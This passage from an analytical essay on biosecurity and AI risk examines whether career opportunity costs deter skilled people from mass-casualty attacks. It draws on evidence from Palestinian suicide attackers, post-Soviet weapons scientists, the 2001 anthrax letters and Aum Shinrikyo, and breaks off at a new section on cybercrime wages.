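If a terrorist organisation prefers educated recruits, graduates can be overrepresented among its attackers even when they are less likely to volunteer. Suppose that a country has 90,000 people with little schooling, of whom 1% volunteer, and 10,000 graduates, of whom 0.1% volunteer. The organisation has 900 volunteers with little schooling and 10 graduates. If it needs 20 people, it takes all 10 graduates, so half of its attackers have degrees, compared with a tenth of the population. Someone who studied only the attackers might conclude that education encourages terrorism, although graduates were a tenth as likely to volunteer. If a recession doubles the number of graduate volunteers, all 20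 attackers will be graduates and the number of attacks will stay the same.

This explanation works only if volunteers outnumber places. A group that struggled to find recruits would have to take whoever came, and its members' education would more closely reflect who was willing to join. Palestinian groups apparently had more volunteers than they could use. A Hamas leader described "hordes of young men who beat on our doors" to Nasra Hassan, a United Nations relief worker who interviewed nearly 250 militants and their associates in the late 1990s.

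Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor, in *Economic Conditions and the Quality of Suicide Terrorism* (2012), tested the model's prediction about recessions. They used Israeli Security Agency reports on 157 Palestinian suicide attackers between September 2000 and December 2006, including 39 whose attacks failed. Thirty-one of the 157 (about 20%) had studied at a university or college, compared with 8% of the Palestinian population. The economists looked up unemployment in each attacker's home district in the quarter before the attack, and controlled for the district's population, Israeli security measures and the year.

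Attackers from districts with higher unemployment were better qualified. Each extra percentage point of unemployment was associated with a rise of 1.37 percentage points in the chance that an attacker had some higher education, 0.62 points in the chance that the attacker was over 20, and 0.81 points in the chance of earlier involvement in terrorism. A one-standard-deviation rise in unemployment increased the chance of higher education by about a third, from roughly 20% to 26%. Districts did not produce more attacks when unemployment rose, which also fits the model. Attackers from districts with high unemployment were more likely to strike large cities, but they did not consistently cause more casualties.

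The estimate for education is less certain than its reported precision suggests. It rests on only 31 educated attackers. Without controls for the year, it was 1.06 and statistically indistinguishable from zero. It was 0.61 in the later period, when data on curfews were available. The sample was also too small for Benmelech and colleagues to compare each district only with itself over time, so lasting differences between districts could account for part of the result.

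A correlation with unemployment also does not prove that lost earnings were the reason. Benmelech and colleagues mention that people without work spend more time with their peers in places such as mosques, where recruiters can find them. Unemployment may also make people angrier. Still, the correlation is hard to reconcile with the idea that only conviction, and not economic prospects, influences educated militants.

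### Attacks that only skilled people can complete

Amodei responds to the evidence on educated terrorists in a footnote. He argues that if an attack demands high ability, the people who succeed must be able almost by definition, even if able people are less likely than others to want to attack. This explanation doesn't require an organisation to choose able recruits, because the difficulty of the task filters out less able attackers.

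In a hypothetical population of a million people, a tenth have the relevant skill. One unskilled person in 10,000 has the motive for an attack, but only one skilled person in 50,000 does, so the filter makes skilled people a fifth as likely to want one. In this example, everyone with the motive tries once.

| | Unskilled people | Skilled people |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 900,000 | 100,000 |
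| Number with the motive | 90 | 2 |
| Chance of success | 0.1% | 50% |
| Expected successes | 0.09 | 1 |
| Expected successes if a tool raises the unskilled chance to 10% | 9 | 1 |

Only 2 of the 92 people with the motive are skilled, but they account for about 92% of expected successes. If a tool raises the unskilled chance of success to 10%, expected successes rise roughly ninefold, from 1.09 to 10, and nine in ten successful attackers are unskilled.

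This shows only that the filter could exist despite the evidence. If skilled people had the motive as often as everyone else, 10 of them would have it. They would produce 5 expected successes, and the skilled share of successes would be 98% instead of 92%. A short list of successful attacks could not distinguish between these two cases, but the tool's effect would differ a good deal. Without the filter, the tool would raise expected successes from 5.09 to 14, less than a threefold increase. The record of past attackers is therefore a poor guide to how much the danger would grow, unless we also know how many people wanted to attack and either failed or never tried.

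Amodei's reply also applies only to difficult attacks. A Hezbollah fighter did not need secondary schooling to attack a military post, and Gambetta and Hertog found that most of the violence they studied required little expertise. For these militants, the explanation must be that organisations chose educated people or that educated people were keener to join.

Gambetta and Hertog's figures for the West fit the view that many terrorists are well educated largely because organisations choose educated volunteers. Among 265 Islamists who had carried out or plotted attacks in Western countries, they could identify only 33 with any university education. They found the occupations of 38 others, all of whom had non-professional jobs. Small groups in the West probably had fewer volunteers to choose from than Hamas did. But graduates in the West also have better jobs, so here too the labour market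 may have kept educated people away from terrorism. Gambetta and Hertog prefer this second explanation.

If organisations turn away volunteers for lack of ability, a tool that supplied the ability would let them use more of their volunteers. It would make less difference to an organisation that already has all the skilled recruits it needs.

### People who expect to die

A suicide attacker gives up all future earnings, and a graduate gives up more than a labourer. If attackers weighed money at all, we might expect payments to their families to matter. Hassan reported that the sponsoring organisation usually gave a family between $3,000 and $5,000, and there were widespread allegations that Saddam Hussein raised the payment to $25,000 in 2002. But Krueger found no fall in suicide attacks shortly after Saddam lost power. Krueger and Malečková conclude that the attackers' main motive was passionate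 support for their movement.

Yet the organisations seem to have believed that volunteers still had something to lose. According to Hassan, they generally rejected people who were their family's only earner or who were married with family responsibilities. Benmelech and colleagues write that groups usually recruited attackers only a few weeks before a mission, partly to give them less time to change their minds. They also argue that attackers already known to Israeli forces were more likely to carry out the mission because they could not safely return home. Some attackers backed out. Conviction can outweigh a career and a family, but these precautions suggest that it does not always do so.

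As the choice rule implies, a career does little to restrain someone with an overwhelming belief in a cause, but a job or a child could matter to a less certain volunteer. Unemployment in the West Bank and Gaza could therefore change who volunteered without affecting the most committed.

Committed terrorists may not want to kill as many people as possible. In *Terrorism Is Not Effective*, the essayist Gwern argues that most terrorists do not behave as if casualties were their main aim. Only about 35% of the more than 19,000 attacks in a database covering 1968 to 2004 injured anyone. Individuals with little training or preparation have sometimes killed more people than well-funded groups did with elaborate plots. Since simple, deadly methods have long been available and terrorists seldom choose them, Gwern concludes that they want something else. In *Terrorism Is Not About Terror*, he argues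 that the usual picture of terrorists as rational strategists is wrong in almost every respect. He proposes that people belong to terrorist groups largely for social reasons, and that years of solitary, tedious preparation would spoil the appeal.

If he is right, we can learn little about the filter from the education of past terrorists, because few of them wanted the kind of harm the filter is meant to prevent. Giving such groups more capable tools might also change less than Amodei fears. But low casualties may reflect not only a lack of interest in killing but also incompetence or fear of losing public support. The Palestinian groups did care about impact. Three-quarters of the attackers in Benmelech and colleagues' data struck large cities, and in earlier work two of the same economists found that better-qualified attackers killed more people.

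Amodei accepts that many violent people might find biological weapons unappealing, but he calls this "very flimsy protection". The 11 September hijackers were willing to put in a great deal of time and effort, and only one attempt to cause mass casualties has to succeed. He also notes that murderers copy one another. Serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common from the 1990s, without any new technology to explain the change. Bostrom's p, the fraction of people who want mass destruction, may therefore be less stable than past attacks suggest. One widely publicised attack could raise it, even if skilled people had as much to lose as before.

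## What did Soviet weapons scientists do when their pay collapsed?

The layoff studies followed ordinary workers, few of whom had knowledge they could use to kill large numbers of people. The collapse of the Soviet Union in December 1991 came closer to testing the filter. Tens of thousands of weapons specialists kept their expertise while their pay and prospects collapsed for reasons unrelated to their characters. If good careers had been the main thing keeping them from misusing their skills, many should have started misusing them in the 1990s.

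Estimates of how many Soviet weapons scientists there were depend on who counts as dangerous. Schweitzer (2000), in *Swords into Market Shares*, put the Soviet weapons workforce at nearly a million scientists, engineers and technicians. About 60,000 had practical experience that a foreign weapons programme might want: 30,000 from the aerospace industry, 20,000 from the nuclear complex and 10,000 from chemistry and biology. In the early 1990s, experts in Washington had worried only about the 500 or so who could lead a programme. Schweitzer thought this number far too low, because most countries of concern already had leaders and wanted people who could solve narrower technical problems.

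State funding for Russian science fell by 75% between 1991 and 1994, according to *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, the Wilson Center's summary of a lecture by the security analyst Deborah Yarsike Ball. Senior scientists were soon earning less than $50 a month. Before the economic reforms, scientists had earned 10 to 20% more than the national average, but by 1996 they earned about a third less, according to *An Analysis of the Brain Drain Phenomenon* (Shalkovskyi, 2002). Some went unpaid for months. In 1996 the director of Chelyabinsk-70, Russia's second-largest nuclear research centre, killed himself because he could not help employees who had gone more than five months without pay and were "close to starvation", according to PONARS Eurasia, a network of regional scholars.

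The sociologist Valentin Tikhonov later surveyed staff in five nuclear cities and three missile enterprises. In the nuclear cities, more than 62% of employees earned less than $50 a month, and 58% of the experts had taken second jobs, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Study Commissioned by the Non-Proliferation Project* (2001).

### Paying scientists to stay

Western governments tried to give these scientists a civilian income they would not want to lose. In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow. From 1994 it paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research on subjects such as cancer drugs and reactor safety. Senior scientists received $20 to $22 a day, when the average Russian wage was about $4, according to *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a review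 by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO.

The policy relied on opportunity cost, since a scientist with a grant would have to give it up to work for Iran or North Korea, and would also lose the foreign colleagues and recognition that came with it. But a determined government could outbid the ISTC. Iran reportedly offered former bioweapons scientists as much as $5,000 a month, whereas ISTC grants paid $400 to $700, according to Jonathan Tucker's *Bioweapons from Russia* (1999). Most of the work was also part-time. In 2000, three-quarters of the senior scientists on American-funded projects spent four and a half months or less on them. At the daily rate, they earned at most roughly $2,000 a year from this work, less than half of Iran's highest reported offer for one month.

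If the grants worked, they probably worked like unemployment insurance in Brazil, by relieving immediate need. A scientist who can feed a family has less reason to take a large sum from a foreign government. American officials also liked that the grants let scientists stay in their home countries.

By March 2001, donors had provided $328.5 million for projects at the ISTC and a sister centre in Ukraine. American money reached about 6,500 senior scientists in 2000, between 9% and 22% of the estimated 30,000 to 75,000 who had worked in Soviet weapons institutes. Over its first 17 years, the ISTC gave more than 2,700 projects over $850 million in grants, according to WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation's Greatest Advocates*. Russia announced in 2010 that it would withdraw from the ISTC.

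Official reviewers could measure the civilian work the ISTC provided much more easily than the misuse it prevented. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996) concluded that the ISTC had met its primary objective of offering weapons scientists other work. In 2004 the US government rated the State Department's wider programme "Moderately Effective" in *Detailed Information on the Nonproliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction Expertise Assessment*. The reviewers credited the programme with helping to keep scientists in the former Soviet Union, but wanted better evidence that those scientists had stayed in peaceful work.

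GAO found that the State Department knew little about what the scientists did when they were not working on its projects. Four biological institutes under the Russian Ministry of Defence had submitted no proposals, so the programme did not reach some of the people who mattered most. In separate testimony on American aid, GAO said it was inherently difficult to judge how the money affected scientists' motivations.

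A parallel programme at the US Department of Energy was meant to draw scientists away from weapons work, but it also helped weapons institutes recruit. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) called for a reassessment of the programme. More than half of the about 6,450 scientists on the projects that GAO analysed did not claim any weapons experience. Officials at ten Russian and Ukrainian weapons institutes told the auditors that the money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists, FEDweek reported.

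### What scientists said they would do

In 2003, Ball and the sociologist Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists. In *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, Ball and Gerber (2005) report that one-fifth said they would consider working for a year in a "rogue" state (Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea). When they presented the survey in a memo for PONARS Eurasia, *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, they noted that they had seen no evidence that Western assistance was effective and little systematic assessment of the threat.

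Scientists with Western grants were about half as likely to consider it as the others. In her lecture, Ball put the shares at 12% and 25%. These figures are best treated as approximate, because half the sample had received such grants, which implies an overall share of 18.5%, slightly below the 21% she gave. Scientists who had done weapons-related research were no more or less willing than their colleagues. However, the survey missed the core of the nuclear complex because Russia's atomic energy ministry had refused access to its institutes.

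The comparison cannot establish Ball's conclusion that "the programs work", because scientists chose whether to apply for grants and funders chose among the applicants. People who sought Western partners may already have disliked the idea of working for Iran, and those who won grants may have had better prospects anyway. The roughly 70 people in the sample who applied and failed would make a fairer comparison group, but the lecture figures combine them with the much larger group who never applied. Ball did report that Western grant holders were less willing than scientists with only Russian grants. This suggests that the ability to win funding does not fully explain the difference, though a preference for the West still could. The State Department's ISTC programme also paid for the survey, and grant holders who knew this had a reason to give a reassuring answer.

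It is also unclear what scientists meant when they said they were willing. The question was about a job in their own field, so a chemist could have said yes with a university post in Damascus in mind. Others may have been willing to do weapons work but unwilling to tell an interviewer. In Tikhonov's survey, 21% of the missile specialists said they would work in another country's military complex. One respondent in the nuclear cities saw nothing wrong with taking any job that paid: "after all, I will be working, not robbing or killing."

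### Where they went

The mass exodus that newspapers predicted in 1992 never happened. If a fifth of Schweitzer's 60,000 specialists had been willing to go, foreign governments would have had 12,000 potential recruits. By the end of the decade, Schweitzer estimated, about a third were still doing weapons work, a third had retired or gone into business, and a third were in their laboratories looking for civilian uses for their skills. At one Moscow institute that had worked on missile defence, the staff fell from more than 10,000 to 2,500, and even managers went unpaid for three years. Physicists there and at other institutes were ready to repair video recorders and car electronics to survive. They said they refused when representatives of Middle Eastern countries approached them about more serious work.

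Iran recruited most actively. Its delegations visited former bioweapons institutes and usually talked about scientific exchanges or trade, but two Russian scientists said the Iranians had asked them outright to help develop biological weapons. According to Tucker, most of those approached turned Iran down, though scientists told the *New York Times* that at least five colleagues had gone there. About 300 others from Biopreparat, the nominally civilian organisation that ran much of the Soviet bioweapons programme, had emigrated to the United States, Europe and elsewhere, but nobody knew how many were in countries seeking biological weapons.

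Shalkovskyi concluded from public sources that Russia lost chemical and biological weapons experts "to a very limited degree", and that Iran and Syria were the only governments known to have seriously considered using these experts. Three Russians at a centre for "ecological protection" in Syria had reportedly worked on a secret Soviet chemical weapons programme. Only one large group is known to have tried to leave. In 1992, the authorities took missile experts from the city of Miass off a plane in Moscow that was bound for North Korea, according to the introduction to Tikhonov's *Russia's Nuclear and Missile Complex* (2001).

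The true numbers must be higher, since both sides had good reason to keep such work secret. Schweitzer thought several hundred Russian researchers of all kinds were probably on temporary assignments in countries of concern in 1996. Specialists could also help a foreign programme without emigrating. Tucker feared some were "moonlighting by modem", and Parrish and Robinson (2000) described a shift from emigration towards training foreign specialists at institutes in the former Soviet Union. Opportunity cost deters this kind of help least, because a scientist who answers questions by e-mail keeps the job, the home and any Western grant. Even if 600 of the 60,000 had sold their skills, that would be only 1%, far below the fifth who told Ball and Gerber they would consider a job.

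### Why so few sold their skills

Western grants cannot explain why the scientists stayed in the early years, because pay had already collapsed in 1992, two years before the ISTC funded its first projects. Biologists waited even longer for support, since only 4% of ISTC projects involved former bioweapons specialists by 1996. Grants may have mattered more later, as savings and patience ran out.

The scientists' expectations explain that period better. According to Schweitzer, almost everyone in the early 1990s, including the specialists, believed the crisis would last only a few years, so a physicist on $50 a month could still have a career to protect, much as Toby's promising schoolboy had one before earning anything. By 1999 that hope had faded, and Schweitzer wrote that "despair was turning into desperation". If expected careers were the main restraint, sales of expertise should have risen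 around then, but the public record is too sparse to show whether they did.

The specialists also had lawful ways to earn money. Shalkovskyi cites an estimate that for every scientist who emigrated, ten left science for other work inside Russia. A career in trade wasted years of training but provided an income, and specialists who moved to the West could sometimes keep doing research. Tucker adds that few Russians wanted to leave family and friends for an alien culture, even for more money. They still had those ties to lose after their pay collapsed.

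Loyalty may have mattered as much as any of this. Schweitzer expected few scientists in sensitive laboratories to respond to foreign approaches without official permission, because they felt loyal to Russia and to their institutes. The scientists Ball and Gerber surveyed generally put the national interest above their own. But loyalty did not stop Igor Domaradskij, a former director of the bioweapons institute at Obolensk. He wrote in his memoir that in March 1992, desperate for work, he offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow and received no reply.

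The natural experiment is also imperfect, because the Soviet state's controls remained after pay collapsed. The security service still watched weapons scientists and could stop them from travelling, as it did with the group from Miass. In the choice rule, c, the chance of being caught, remained high after T had fallen. Many specialists may also have had less to sell than outsiders feared. Smithson reports in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (2025) that, because of secrecy rules, few bioweapons scientists knew the full scope of the work even at their own institute. Know-how gained in a team can also be hard to use alone.

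Earnings collapsed and very few scientists are known to have sold their skills, which counts against the idea that current earnings were the main restraint. It is weaker evidence against the idea that they held back because of everything else they could lose, and it doesn't show whether that mattered more than loyalty or fear of the security service. The temptation also differed from the one that worries Amodei, because Iran was offering a salary and a scientist who accepted could leave the decision to use the weapon to a government. The layoff studies would lead us to expect no independent mass attacks by former Soviet weapons scientists, and none are known.

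### When the state provides the career

These scientists had joined weapons programmes because the Soviet state made that a good career. Workers in the closed nuclear cities had higher pay and better food and consumer goods than people elsewhere, and their housing was usually free. These benefits attracted top graduates from the best universities. The bioweapons programme also recruited elite scientists and gave them good pay, access to special shops, and holidays. Smithson, who interviewed more than 100 of them, estimates that the programme employed about 65,000 people.

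Most of the elite scientists accepted what looked like ordinary research jobs on viruses or bacteria. Managers later told some of them that the work had a military purpose, at first describing it as defence against an American programme. Only those with a higher clearance learned that it was offensive. One scientist vomited within minutes of hearing that the research was for weapons. Many had moral objections but believed they could not quit without extreme consequences. The ethical code that Schneier expects long training to instil may have made them unhappy, but it did not stop the programme.

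A government that wants such weapons can reverse the filter's incentives. Its scientists give up no lawful earnings by working on them, because that is their job, and they risk their careers and freedom if they refuse. The filter can restrain individuals, and groups that cannot offer a scientist a career, but not states.

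## Why have so few people with biological expertise attacked anyone?

Most biologists have never worked for a weapons programme, and attacks by them are extremely rare. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedical science every year, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. Yet Olvera counts only one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001. Whether this shows unusual restraint depends first on how many people could have carried out an attack.

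### How many people could do it?

Olvera reports two estimates of how many Americans have the means to misuse viruses. Matt Sharkey, of the research organisation RAND, started with about 100,000 life scientists and doctoral students at universities. He removed those who lacked the skills or equipment, or who could not have worked out the method from published research, and was left with 6,000 to 10,000. Including industry could as much as triple the total.

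Michael Montague, of the Archimedes Network and the Quantum Biology Institute, started with 400,000 to 700,000 people because he included technicians and scientists in industry. He assumed that one in ten had the most difficult know-how, that one laboratory in ten had the right equipment, and that one person in 100 could work unsupervised for long enough without anyone noticing. Multiplying these together leaves 40 to 70 people.

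The two men disagreed mainly about how hard one stage of the work is and whether anyone would notice a colleague using the laboratory at night. Supervision affects the total more. Without the one-in-100 assumption, Montague's figure would be 4,000 to 7,000, close to Sharkey's figure for universities.

A small group can easily go years without an attack even if its members are dangerous. If nobody in a group of 20,000 attacks for ten years, we can be about 95% confident that the average member's chance of attacking was below 1 in 67,000 a year. For a group of 50 over the same period, we could conclude only that the chance was below 1 in 167, which would be alarmingly high for any profession. Even the larger group's record would not show that biologists are safer than other people, since mass killers are rare in every occupation.

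### An expert with a career to save

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American media organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The US Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concludes that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's infectious disease institute, was solely responsible. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment, so the case never went to trial.

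Ivins had most of the things that are supposed to restrain an expert. He had spent more than 20 years at the institute and was one of the country's leading anthrax researchers. Gustavson's *Risky Business* summarises a lecture in which the psychiatrist Ronald Schouten described Ivins as a respected scientist, husband and father who wrote witty poems for retiring colleagues. One co-worker told an investigator there was no way Ivins had carried out the attacks.

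If he did do it, he gave up almost no lawful earnings beforehand, so T in the choice rule was close to zero. His employer already paid him to work in a suitable laboratory, and he could stay late without losing wages. His stake, K, was large, but he would lose it only if the authorities caught him, and he remained free for nearly seven years.

The Justice Department argues that Ivins acted because his career was under threat. The vaccine he worked on was failing to meet its potency standard, and critics blamed it for illnesses among veterans of the 1991 Gulf War. His managers were considering moving him to another disease. One of them recalled him protesting, "I am an anthrax researcher! This is what I do." Within months of the anthrax letters, regulators approved the vaccine even though it did not meet the original standard. He also received an award for his work, though prosecutors accept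 that he could hardly have expected this.

On this account, his career gave him a reason to attack, because an anthrax scare might save his life's work. That raised V, the value of success. His career also deterred him less than before, because he already expected to lose much of it. He resembles Cressey's embezzlers, who stole to protect a position they were afraid of losing.

A panel of six psychiatrists and three other experts reviewed Ivins's psychiatric records and found much older problems. It concluded that he had acted both for revenge and to redeem his vaccine work, Good Morning America reported in 2011. *Lessons not learned* (Culp, 2013) reports that the panel also found he had committed repeated break-ins and burglaries over the 20 years before the letters and had told only his psychiatrists. If so, a doctorate and two decades of steady work had not screened out a man with a long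 secret history of crime. It is also unclear what a better screen would look for, since no panel member believed that bioterrorists have a recognisable profile (Virtual Biosecurity Center, *Amerithrax*, 2012).

The case against Ivins is also disputed. The National Research Council reviewed the scientific evidence at the FBI's request and reported in 2011 that science alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The genetic results were consistent with a flask that Ivins kept, but the link was weaker than the Justice Department had stated. The reviewers could draw no significant conclusion about the sender's skill. They did not assess the rest of the criminal investigation or take a view on anyone's guilt.

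PBS also reported that security at the institute had been poor and that many people had access to anthrax, although the Justice Department says its investigators ruled out everyone else with access to the flask. If someone else sent the letters, we do not know what that person had to lose.

### A cult that recruited scientists

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo was undoubtedly responsible for the attacks attributed to it, including the 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway, which killed 14 people with the nerve agent sarin. Its founder, Chizuo Matsumoto, practised acupuncture and massage before he opened a yoga studio in the mid-1980s and renamed himself Shoko Asahara. By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

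Asahara had no scientific career to give up, but by 1990 he had plenty to lose because he led Aum, a rich cult with thousands of followers. That year Aum spent millions of dollars on a parliamentary election and won hardly any votes. Bleek thinks this defeat changed Asahara's aim from surviving the apocalypse to starting it. The prospect of losing what he had did not stop him, perhaps because property and reputation matter little to someone who believes the world is about to end.

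Seiichi Endo, who led the biological work, was closer to the promising PhD whom Amodei describes. He had a first degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and went on to doctoral studies in virology. He gave up the prospect of an ordinary scientific career for Aum, but probably not to make weapons, since Aum began as a peaceful group and Asahara's inner circle grew out of a core of early members. By the time Asahara wanted biological weapons, Endo's realistic alternative was life as a former cult member, which was worth much less to him than the career he had once expected.

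Aum also gave its scientists buildings, equipment and a budget of millions of dollars. Few criminal groups can offer a biologist something this close to a career, but the Soviet state could.

Later crimes made it harder to leave the cult. After a follower drowned by accident during a ritual in 1988, Asahara had the body burned in secret. Members killed the dead man's best friend when he tried to leave, and then murdered a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and baby son. About a dozen people in the inner circle carried out the cult's crimes. For someone who already faced arrest for murder, another crime added little to the expected punishment, while leaving could get them killed or exposed, so having more to lose became a reason to stay.

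Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks are not known to have harmed anyone. The fullest account, *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011), draws on interviews with leading members, some of them on death row. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that project, believes so much went wrong that solving any one problem would probably not have been enough for the attacks to succeed. He blames the cult's bungling as much as the difficulty of the task. The cult's biologist, Endo, had trained in a different branch of biology from the one he needed, and Danzig stressed the importance of a "hands-on feel" for the work when he presented the findings (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

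Opportunity cost did not keep trained people out of Aum Shinrikyo, but it may have kept out more skilled ones. The cult attracted people who felt their lives lacked purpose, and a specialist with the right experience and a good job had little reason to join. We can't tell whether Aum lacked such specialists because they had too much to lose or because there were so few.

### What the other explanations predict

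Opportunity cost is one of four main explanations for the rarity of biological attacks. All four predict that successful attacks will be rare, so we cannot tell which is right from the small number of successes, but they make different predictions about who would try.

| Explanation | Experts | Other people with the motive |
|---|---|---|
| Experts have too much to lose | Seldom attack anyone by any means | Try, but usually fail |
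| Know-how and organisation are scarce | Try as often as other people, but usually fail | Try, but fail |
| Biological weapons suit few aims | Use other weapons | Use other weapons |
| Laboratories supervise their staff | Hold back where colleagues would notice | Have no laboratory to use |

Known attempts are rare too. Steph Batalis, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Transformer that there had been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history. If a lack of know-how were the only barrier, we might expect more failed attempts, because people often try things without realising how hard they are. But some failures go unnoticed. Aum released material around Tokyo several times in the early 1990s, and the authorities did not realise what it was until after the subway attack.

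Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, of George Mason University, argues in her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons* that the main barrier to building these weapons is acquiring tacit knowledge and the organisation needed to use it. She and a colleague interviewed people who had worked in the American and Soviet bioweapons programmes. In an interview on the podcast *Hear This Idea*, she explains that expertise from civilian biology does not transfer easily to weapons. When the Soviet Union staffed a new institute with leading virologists, they needed about five years to learn the work, even with teachers from an existing weapons institute. Veterans of the American programme told her they had needed about two decades.

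Opportunity cost cannot explain why the Soviet virologists failed for years to make weapons, since the work did not put their careers at risk. If civilian experts are equally unprepared, we can infer little about their motives from how few have attacked anyone.

Organisation matters because a large weapons project needs more skills than one person has. In a review of the book, Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) describe how rigid planning and secrecy led Soviet staff to fake results, and how poor coordination and repeated reorganisation held back the American programme. A lone attacker avoids these problems but has no colleagues to supply the missing skills.

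However, both programmes were meant to build arsenals for war, which is much harder than making a weapon that could kill a few people. If Ivins sent the letters, one experienced person made one without a team.

The barrier may also be weakening. Eden asks whether the argument will hold for gene-editing tools that appeared as the book was being finished. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera considers hands-on skill a real barrier today but expects automated laboratories to replace more of it. A reader who had worked with DNA replied that the essay exaggerated the skill required and that Aum's "freakish incompetence" might not be repeated. The SecureBio researchers who call the tacit knowledge barrier a myth would probably agree about the skill required.

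**Biological weapons suit few aims.** The best evidence that they are unattractive comes from governments, which can pay scientists to make them. Cross and Carus (2025), in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*, count only about two dozen countries with organised programmes since 1900, and never more than ten at once. Only Japan has used the weapons on a large scale, against China during the Second World War. Cross and Carus argue that governments held back mostly because the weapons were of little use to them. In their view, moral norms mattered less, and states readily sign treaties against weapons they do not want.

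The careers scientists would have to give up cannot explain why states have shown restraint, because a state programme offers its scientists a career. A lack of know-how might explain some of this restraint, since only the United States and the Soviet Union are known to have developed the means for large-scale attacks.

Aum's leaders also came to doubt biological weapons. After their biological attacks failed, they used chemical weapons instead, and Asahara decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to waste the time of groups like his. Several senior American public figures drew the opposite lesson from Aum and predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five or ten years, according to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019). Cross and Carus know of no biological attack since the 2001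 letters.

Ivins's alleged motive fits this explanation well. An anthrax scare might save a struggling anthrax vaccine in a way that a bomb could not. If the Justice Department is right, the only fatal attack in decades came from someone with an unusual aim that no other weapon could serve.

Formal vetting did little to stop Ivins. The Army had his permission to read his psychiatric records but never read them, and the panel concluded that the attacks "could have been anticipated" and prevented. Gustavson reports that Ivins put question marks beside questions about mental illness on his security forms and that nobody followed up. Officials also did not read letters from his therapists because the letters were long and hard to read.

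Culp complains that biologists at universities and companies face even less scrutiny. Two expert panels decided against checks as intrusive as those for nuclear scientists, such as annual psychological assessments and video monitoring. They preferred a "culture of responsibility" in which researchers would report problems in themselves and their colleagues. If formal vetting were the main restraint, we would expect more attacks from lightly supervised university laboratories than from military ones. The only suspected attacker worked for the Army, although one case is not enough to settle the matter.

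Everyday supervision by colleagues may matter more. The Justice Department investigated a commercial laboratory that also held anthrax and found that nobody there worked alone during normal hours and that staff billed every minute to a contract. An employee would have found it very hard to prepare an attack in secret, however little they had to lose. Supervision also makes a career a stronger deterrent, because it raises c, the chance of capture.

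Much of the evidence, including the thousands of new biologists each year, the few attacks and the failed predictions, is what we would expect whether experts are content, unable, uninterested or watched. David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that most people don't want to commit terrorism because "They're busy". This is close to the opportunity-cost argument, but that argument requires virologists to be less willing than other people, and Manheim's explanation applies equally to plumbers.

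Rates of ordinary violence would better test whether experts hold back because they have too much to lose. If they do, biologists should also commit fewer shootings and stabbings than other people of the same age and sex. A lack of weapons know-how, the drawbacks of biological weapons and the supervision of laboratories could not explain a low rate of those crimes. A low rate would not show whether careers, temperament or professional ethics restrained biologists, but researchers could measure it without waiting for another biological attack.

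### A capable person with an unusual conviction

Past attackers may be a poor guide to future ones. In *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks*, Jeff Kaufman (2023) notes that the deadliest terrorist attack killed about 3,000 people and the deadliest biological attack by an individual or small group killed five. Kaufman, who works on detecting engineered pandemics, still thinks a small group may one day be able to kill everyone. He expects new technology to make an attack easier and to attract people with aims that terrorists have not had.

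Someone who sincerely believed the world would be better without humans, perhaps because they cared deeply about animals or wanted to end suffering, would regard a small attack as pointless cruelty. They would act only if they had a reasonable chance of killing everyone, and until now nobody has had one. Such people would therefore be missing from the history of terrorism even if they existed, and they could start to act once the technology improved, without any change in their beliefs.

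People who wanted to kill everyone would not be restrained by their careers, because they would expect to die too. An epidemic is useless for most political aims because its spread can't be controlled, but uncontrolled spread would suit their aims. They might also have the patience and stable temperament that are supposed to make experts safe. Kaufman thinks these views are disproportionately common among serious, engineering-minded people, some of whom could work in secret for years because they were convinced they were doing right. Of the four explanations, only scarce know-how and supervision would still offer protection.

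Kaufman accepts that such views are uncommon but gives no figures for how many people hold them. Asahara is a partial precedent, since he wanted an apocalypse and persuaded trained people to help him. But he expected his followers to survive, and he was willing to kill on a small scale.

As in Bostrom's argument, the danger depends heavily on how many people have the ability. If one capable person in a million had this conviction and would act on it, a group of 20,000 would have about a 2% chance of including such a person, and Montague's group of 40 to 70 would have almost no chance. If better tools gave five million people the ability, we would expect about five such people.

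Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about skilled people with AI help than about novices. A disgruntled virologist would need less help than an untrained person with the same motive. Kaufman's argument implies that a virologist who attacked would not have to be disgruntled, unemployed or visibly unstable.

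## Does cybercrime pay skilled people less than lawful work?

Unlike biological attacks, cybercrime is common, and criminals hire enough programmers that they advertise jobs with stated wages. If lost earnings deter skilled people from crime, it should pay less than lawful work for the same skills, at least after allowing for the risk of prison.

### Criminal and lawful wages

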